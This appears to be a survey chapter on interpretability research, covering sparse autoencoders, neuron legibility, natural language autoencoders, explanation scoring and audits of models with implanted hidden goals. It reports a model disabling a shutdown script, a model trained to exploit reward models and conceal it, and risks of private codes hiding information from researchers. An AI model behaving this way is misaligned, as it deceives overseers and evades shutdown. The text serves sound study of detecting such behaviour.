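If an SAE finds a network's own variables, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting points. The SAEs had about 131,000 features each and were trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, but they shared only about 30% of their features.

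The two SAEs may have found different selections of the network's real variables, just as two people who each write down a hundred animals will produce different lists of real animals. They could also have divided the same information differently, as with Paris and its two components, in which case some of the features might correspond to nothing the network uses. The overlap figure alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, the dictionary from a single run is not the definitive list of the network's variables.

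Interpretability methods can also find convincing features where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to social emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. The comparison with a random network in the Othello experiments was a test of this kind.

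A dictionary might still be useful without being complete or unique. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then tried them on practical tasks. The team predicted that a probe built from a few recognisable SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team's account of what it learned, reports that this prediction "by and large seems to have been false". SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of a chosen area of knowledge from a model.

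Other comparisons gave similar results. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark built on Google's Gemma 2 models, tested methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model towards it. The best way to steer was to ask for the concept in the prompt. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to take the average activation on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

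These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the methods that detect concepts well learn from labelled examples, and an SAE's main advantage is that it doesn't need them. But they do show that someone who already knows which variable they want should usually collect examples of it and train a probe.

Steering with an SAE feature can also change concepts the researcher didn't mean to change. *From Isolation to Entanglement* studied known concepts such as sentiment, tense and grammatical voice, and found that changing one feature often changed several of them. This happened even though the effect of changing one feature almost never depended on another. So a researcher can't infer that two features control different things just because they lie in separate parts of the activation space and don't interfere with each other. If someone suppressed a "deception" feature and the model became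 more honest, they would still have to check what else had changed.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions the assumption behind these methods, that a direction in activation space stands for a concept. If it did, adding twice as much of the direction should produce more of the same concept. But Hewitt trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated third.

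Hewitt deliberately searched for such vectors, so their existence doesn't show that the directions in an ordinary SAE behave as badly. He accepts that linear probes and steering often work. But an SAE rebuilds every activation by adding directions, and Hewitt's vectors show that adding directions in a language model need not combine their meanings. As with the "carry" that Llama didn't use for addition, researchers have to test each intervention rather than rely on what the direction is supposed to represent.

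### Google DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would instead work on specific safety problems, using whatever methods helped.

The team was disappointed with both its own progress and other people's. SAEs still left a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Existing techniques also struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps, which produced the behaviour that now mattered for safety.

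The team also thought it had measured the wrong thing. In 2024 it had improved its SAEs by reducing the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Zero error would have been very valuable, but the team couldn't say what a small reduction meant, or how low the error had to be for any particular purpose. It now recommends that researchers first choose a *proxy task*, a problem on today's models with a measurable result, such as working out a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It then recommends trying the simplest methods first.

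In one of its own investigations, the team used simple methods to explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the behaviour came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

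The team still rates SAEs highly for one purpose, finding things nobody expected. For example, researchers used SAEs to discover that language models represent whether they can recall any facts about a person or thing they are asked about. Once someone has proposed such a variable, the team thinks it is better to build a dataset to study it directly.

One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and wouldn't have achieved much if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. The team partly agreed. It thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suspects that too many already do, because they enjoy that work most.

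Whether the change of course is a setback for inner alignment depends on how people want to use a network's variables. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search requires people to identify a goal and the process that pursues it, and nothing in the team's experience suggests that they will soon be able to. A monitor that raises an alarm, or an investigator looking for leads, can work with much less information about the network.

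A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. The team had mainly aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the need for interpretability. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable check. Models have also misbehaved, which has created a need to find out what they were "thinking" when they acted.

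### Whether neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. OpenAI researchers that year counted about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure.

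Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and helped write the work that introduced superposition. In his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), he argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence.

His strongest case comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers first described the problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If networks combined unrelated concepts because they lacked capacity, the smaller versions should have been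 harder to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect more things, each related to what it already detects. He describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected a random mix of things, although each addition was related to an earlier one.

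Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. In audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says these figures depend on the threshold for a weak response and on what counts as one job.

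*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, gives firmer measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides many of its neurons into groups and sends each token to only a few groups. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role far more important than the rest. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

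Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, partly agreed, for a different reason. A transformer carries its activation through the network in the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to it, multiplied by the neuron's current output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* therefore examines what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the Bible's fourth Gospel.

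Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because it doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

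Both sides may be right about different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and the residual stream needs compression much more. If so, the neurons could be readable even if the residual stream is not. The dictionaries that Anthropic trained in 2024 described the residual stream, so readable neurons alone would not make such dictionaries unnecessary.

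The most detailed reply is about how many neurons there are to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, across 23 open models, how many neurons a model needs on each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than the same 2.9%.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
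| Largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The share falls as models grow, but the number rises about twentyfold. Goodfire's figure also looks less impressive when all active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen groups, but they left untouched another group that is always active. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

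By these counts, a large model has too many active neurons, even for a single token, for anyone to understand it by reading them one at a time. The counts are consistent with the claim that individual neurons are legible. Checking Cammarata's 90% directly requires other people to label a sample of neurons, and inneratom-ai was still planning such a study at the end of November 2026.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which texts researchers use. People want interpretability partly to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that seems to have one job on ordinary text might do something else on the rare prompts that matter most for safety, and CoinRun shows how easily a rare case can be missing from the data.

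A clear practical advantage of neurons is that nobody has to train anything to get them. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. The detection results are consistent with those from SAEs, where labels also helped when they were available.

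### Translating activations into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a whole activation in ordinary sentences, so researchers don't have to choose a unit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built NLAs for several Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt in which one token has been replaced by the activation **h**, and it writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only *z* and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error

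L = E‖**h** − R(*z*)‖²

where R(*z*) is the reconstructor's answer. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the remaining error and V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A reconstructor that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

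A verbaliser that starts as an unmodified copy of the language model produces nonsense, because it hasn't been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on examples before starting reinforcement learning. They collected activations from the ends of passages and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each passage. The verbaliser learned to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This usually brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

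The warm start probably also affects how the explanations sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the passage. An NLA's explanations therefore began as one model's guesses about another model's thoughts, so their resemblance to thoughts is weak evidence that they are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases.

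The loss doesn't require the explanation to make sense to a person, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the score improved. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

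### Editing a rhyme

A more demanding test is to edit an explanation and check whether the model's behavior changes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned its rhyme.

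The researchers rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two resulting activations as a steering vector at that one position. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers.

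The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Simply replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may explain part of the failure.

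The successes might also have a simpler explanation. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely, regardless of what the model was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit mentioned no particular number, so it seems to have changed something the choice depended on. But the behaviour itself varies with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

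### False details

NLA explanations often contain plainly false statements. The rhyme explanations quoted earlier lines that weren't in the prompt. An explanation of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly level during training even as the reconstructions improved.

Statements in the explanations about the general theme of a passage are right more often than statements about specific details, and most false statements are at least related to the subject. A statement is also more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations rather than relying on single claims. They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements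 worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

All these checks compare statements about the text the model was reading with the text itself. The statements that matter for inner alignment are about what the model believes or intends, which nobody can look up. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern to hold for them, but the researchers didn't test this. A verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE or a probe is less able to do this because it only performs simple operations on the activation.

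The verbaliser resembles the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted in their example of the diamond in the vault. After the warm start, an NLA's training uses no human answers about the world, so nothing pushes the verbaliser to report what a person would believe, as the human simulator does. But the training doesn't reward truth either. If the reconstructor learns that a certain false sentence usually accompanies a certain activation, that sentence helps it reconstruct the activation as much as a true one would.

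### A lead that nobody had thought of

The best argument for searching without labels comes from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian even before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne.

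In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the new language well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English and left the answer in the original language.

Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for this. They got the idea from the NLA's explanation and confirmed it in the training data, so the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the explanation. They have since used NLAs in the same way to look for hidden goals and for signs that a model believes it is being tested.

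An explanation that doesn't mention a goal provides much weaker evidence. Each NLA reads only one layer, and in an audit of a model with an implanted goal, an NLA trained near the middle of the network picked up references to the goal that one trained at a later layer missed. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it. Computation limits the search too. Training an NLA for the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors, and writing hundreds of tokens about every activation becomes impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose where to look, which brings back some of the guesswork that a search without labels was meant to avoid.

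## Human and automated judgements of what a variable means

Whichever method finds a feature, someone still has to say what it means. A label such as "Paris" or "deception" implies that people would recognise the pattern and agree that the word fits. Asking people for their opinions can give erratic results, as it did with the CoinRun features, so larger studies have tried to use tasks with right and wrong answers.

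### Matching units to labelled concepts

An early approach used pictures that people had already labelled. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several image collections in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including lamps, legs, stripes and colours. A unit in an image-recognition network responds at many positions in a picture, so the researchers could map where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared this map with the area that people had marked for each concept:

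IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

They added up the areas over the whole dataset and counted the unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap divided by the total area covered was above 0.04. This is a low bar, because two areas of the same size need to share only about 8% of each to pass it.

Crowd workers then looked at the 15 image patches that most activated each unit and judged whether a label described most of them. Among the interpretable units in the last layer tested, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%, because the image collections had few words for the simple patterns those units detect. A unit will look meaningless if the collections have no word for what it detects.

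Bau and colleagues also mixed the last layer's 256 units into random new directions. The mixing preserved all the layer's information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that network, at least, human concepts lined up with single units far more often than with random directions.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to SAEs for image models. It matches features to concepts that people have annotated, then checks each match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse on this check, and moderate sizes gave the best results.

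### Predicting what activates a unit

People can understand what a unit responds to without having a word for it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by showing participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

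More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision networks. With photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of one million, but neither kind of scale made units easier to predict. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. (GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, which Cammarata later made much more readable by changing its architecture.)

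The 80% figure depends on an easy test, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with images from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but had learned much less about how it responds to other images.

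Studies that ask whether a label fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly have the same weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that these studies never check whether other images that fit the label activate the neuron. In their own study, they had crowd workers judge whether a concept was present in images from the whole range of activations, and correlated the answers with the neuron's activity.

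Crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts, so most of their reports of a rare concept will be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard. Workers will correctly report about 9 of them, but they will also report lizards in about 129 of the other 990 images, so only about 6% of their lizard reports will be right. Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by statistically combining several people's ratings and choosing the most informative images, which cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. For the two vision networks they studied, the best labels were weighted combinations of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which did better than descriptions from language models.

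### Explanations written and scored by a language model

Human studies can't cover millions of features, so most current work uses a language model to judge what they mean. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron based on passages that activate it. It then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

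OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. It reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

A made-up neuron that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to other pets shows what such a score can miss. For simplicity, each snippet has a single activation.

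| Snippet | True activation | Predicted from "dogs" | Predicted from "pets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barked | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Her puppy slept | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| The cat purred | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| A hamster ran | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Share prices fell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with true values** | | **0.96** | **0.65** |

The label "dogs" scores far better than "pets", although it misses two of the four snippets that activate the neuron. "Pets" identifies all four but loses points because it overestimates the weak activations. The correlation mostly reflects the strong activations. Someone who relied on the label "dogs" would not expect the neuron to be active in a conversation about cats.

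The choice of test passages makes this worse. The score uses five passages with the strongest activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Even if 1% of passages contained "2001", five random passages would include one only 4.9% of the time, so the false label would usually get a perfect score.

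Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences chosen to expose both kinds of error. When a word fitted the explanation, the neuron activated 64% of the time. When the neuron activated, the word fitted the explanation only 50% of the time. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

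### What newer scoring finds

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the scoring model reads a passage and judges whether it activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether those words activate the feature. On the five snippets above, "pets" would score five out of five in detection and "dogs" would score three.

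They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the older simulation method and 0.59 for detection. Explanations that a model wrote from only the examples with the strongest activations were precise but missed weaker activations, while those based on the whole range of activations were sometimes too vague.

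A feature can have a high automated score and still fail to activate on new text that matches its explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated text to match features' explanations and found eight features with automated scores above 0.9 that never activated on it, although the generated passages may have been at fault for three of them. It also found features with low scores that looked perfectly interpretable.

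The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the text, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and their wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. Average scores hardly changed, but for most scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features on one random sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another no more than expected by chance. An investigator who examines only the "best-explained" features may therefore be looking at an almost arbitrary selection.

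Detection was the most stable method, and fuzzing was unreliable in every comparison, even though it had agreed best with human ratings. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that fuzzing's true and false examples can often be told apart by counting their marked tokens, without reading the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, false examples for one GPT-2 model had 3.6 marked tokens on average and true ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. That rule needed to know how many marks the false examples had, but a version without this information was still 90.2% accurate on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

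Chen found no sign that the language models used the number of marks, and did not show that published rankings of features were wrong. When Chen removed such clues by using ordinary stretches of text, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it received the feature's own explanation, and 0.01 when it received another feature's. The explanations therefore carry information, but an accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a rule that ignores the explanation would be on the same examples.

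### A meaning that changes with the dataset

A consistent set of examples can mislead even a careful reader. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets could have labelled the neuron with confidence.

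They found the same problem more widely. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or a random direction, or were chosen at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

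They attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the few sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset are about different things from those in another.

Some directions may still have a general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues found words whose frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction, and a minority of these trends appeared in more than one dataset. They recommend testing every label on several datasets.

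Their result seems to conflict with *Network Dissection*, where random directions matched far fewer concepts than single units did. However, the two studies used different networks and different tests. Bau and colleagues compared each unit with labels across a whole image collection, while Bolukbasi's annotators saw only ten sentences at a time. A direction with no general meaning can pass the ten-sentence test much more easily.

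### Good scores from random networks

Networks with random weights make a useful comparison, as in the Othello experiments. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. A larger language model then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. In many cases the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at larger sizes.

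The labels for the random networks may still be correct. A random network passes on information about which word it has received, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "dog", and "dog" will be the right label. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. This destroyed the information about which word it was, and scores fell nearly to chance. A good score can therefore reflect regularities in the text that have nothing to do with what the network learned.

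Heap and colleagues say their results do not show that SAEs fail on trained models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random copies mostly still responded to one word or a few. Standard scores don't measure this difference. Earlier studies also found clear gaps between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in networks trained on chess. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts, unlike most concepts in language, are not necessarily rare. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found, according to Chen's summary, that even SAEs with random feature directions scored close to trained ones.

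### Agreement on a label and use of the variable

Language models have become good substitutes for human judges. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini used explanations of 30 features to predict activations, and the model matched the people's answers 97.3% of the time. The resulting scores correlated less closely, at 0.74. Each person made only about 15 predictions per feature, so one disagreement could change a score noticeably. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated explanations of 40 features without seeing the automated scores. One agreed with the system about whether the explanation was plausible in 38 cases, and the other in 37.

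Such agreement is good evidence that a label describes what people would see in the examples, but however many judges agree, it is not evidence that the network uses the variable. Huang and colleagues tested use of the variable directly with interchange interventions, for example on a neuron labelled "years" and prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no sign that neurons played the causal role their labels suggested. Many neurons may contribute to the same computation, so that changing one has little effect, but even then one neuron's label is a poor guide to what the network does.

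Labels that describe only the text that activates a feature can also miss its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. They therefore also score each explanation by how well it predicts the effect of changing the feature. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test.

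People can judge what a network uses if they have the right evidence. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study with 50 participants and two classifiers of captioned images. The researchers knew that one classifier relied on the caption and the other on the object, so they could check participants' answers. When participants saw maps of the pixels that mattered most, only 52% correctly identified whether a classifier relied on the caption or the object. They were almost always right when they saw scores for how much moving the activations towards each concept changed the classifier's output.

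### Concepts that people have no word for

All these methods rely on a suitable label existing. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt that one always does, because language models can form concepts from far more text than any person could read. They propose inventing new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples ask for, say, a "~concept answer" and show answers with a certain property. They then ask the model what the word means and test its description by using it in place of the word.

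*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a word that stood for very short answers. When asked for synonyms, the model, Gemma 3 4B, suggested "lack", which looked like a mistake. But asking it for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than a list of ingredients. Asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse style. "Lack" also had some effect on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A human judge would probably have rejected this label, although it predicted Gemma's behaviour better than the obvious English one.

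Another word stood for incorrect answers, which the model described as showing no understanding of the prompt. The researchers also combined new words to ask for several properties at once, and this worked better than giving the model a few examples.

These experiments show that a new word can represent a pattern and that a model can partly explain it. They don't yet show that people can learn a concept they lacked, because the researchers chose properties they already understood, such as brevity. The words also came from examples of behaviour, not from a feature that someone had found in the activations but couldn't name.

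Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. Ayonrinde has separately proposed ways to teach people the missing concepts. The two views conflict only if some of a network's variables are too complicated for anyone to learn. If a learned goal involved such a variable, the closest English description might fit every example that people had checked and still fail in a new situation, as "get the coin" did.

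## Tests on models with a deliberately implanted goal

If an investigator reports that an ordinary language model has a hidden goal, there is no known answer to check the report against. Some researchers get around this by training a model to have a particular flaw, then asking people or other models to identify it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

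In most of these experiments, the training directly teaches the unwanted behaviour. A model that learns a bad goal because its training rewarded that goal is inner aligned in the strict sense, since its learned objective matches the base objective. The experiments can therefore show whether an investigator would detect a bad goal, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces one.

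### A model that exploits reward models

Researchers have tried several methods on a language model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model was trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models imitate those raters imperfectly, so some answers score higher than they deserve.

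Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe training a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages. In the first stage, the model read invented documents about a nonexistent paper, attributed to an Oxford research group, that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others could hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal this. It put chocolate in recipes, asked users for tips and broke coding conventions.

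This training could have produced either 47 separate habits or a single aim of giving whatever answers a reward model would score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model as having the single aim. The two possibilities would lead to different behavior in new cases, as "get the coin" and "go right" do in CoinRun. A model with the single aim would also act on the other five preferences, which the second stage left out.

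Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. This was encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare methods of investigation, and a team can take part only once because afterwards it knows the answer.

### Automated auditors

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the teams with a language model that plans and carries out the investigation. This auditor can talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used those tools to hypothesize that the target recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this.

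A single auditor found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Bricken and colleagues ran many auditors in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this target model while developing the auditor, so success rates may be lower on models not used in development.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to success. Auditors using an SAE could succeed when it was trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when its training data didn't include the invented documents.

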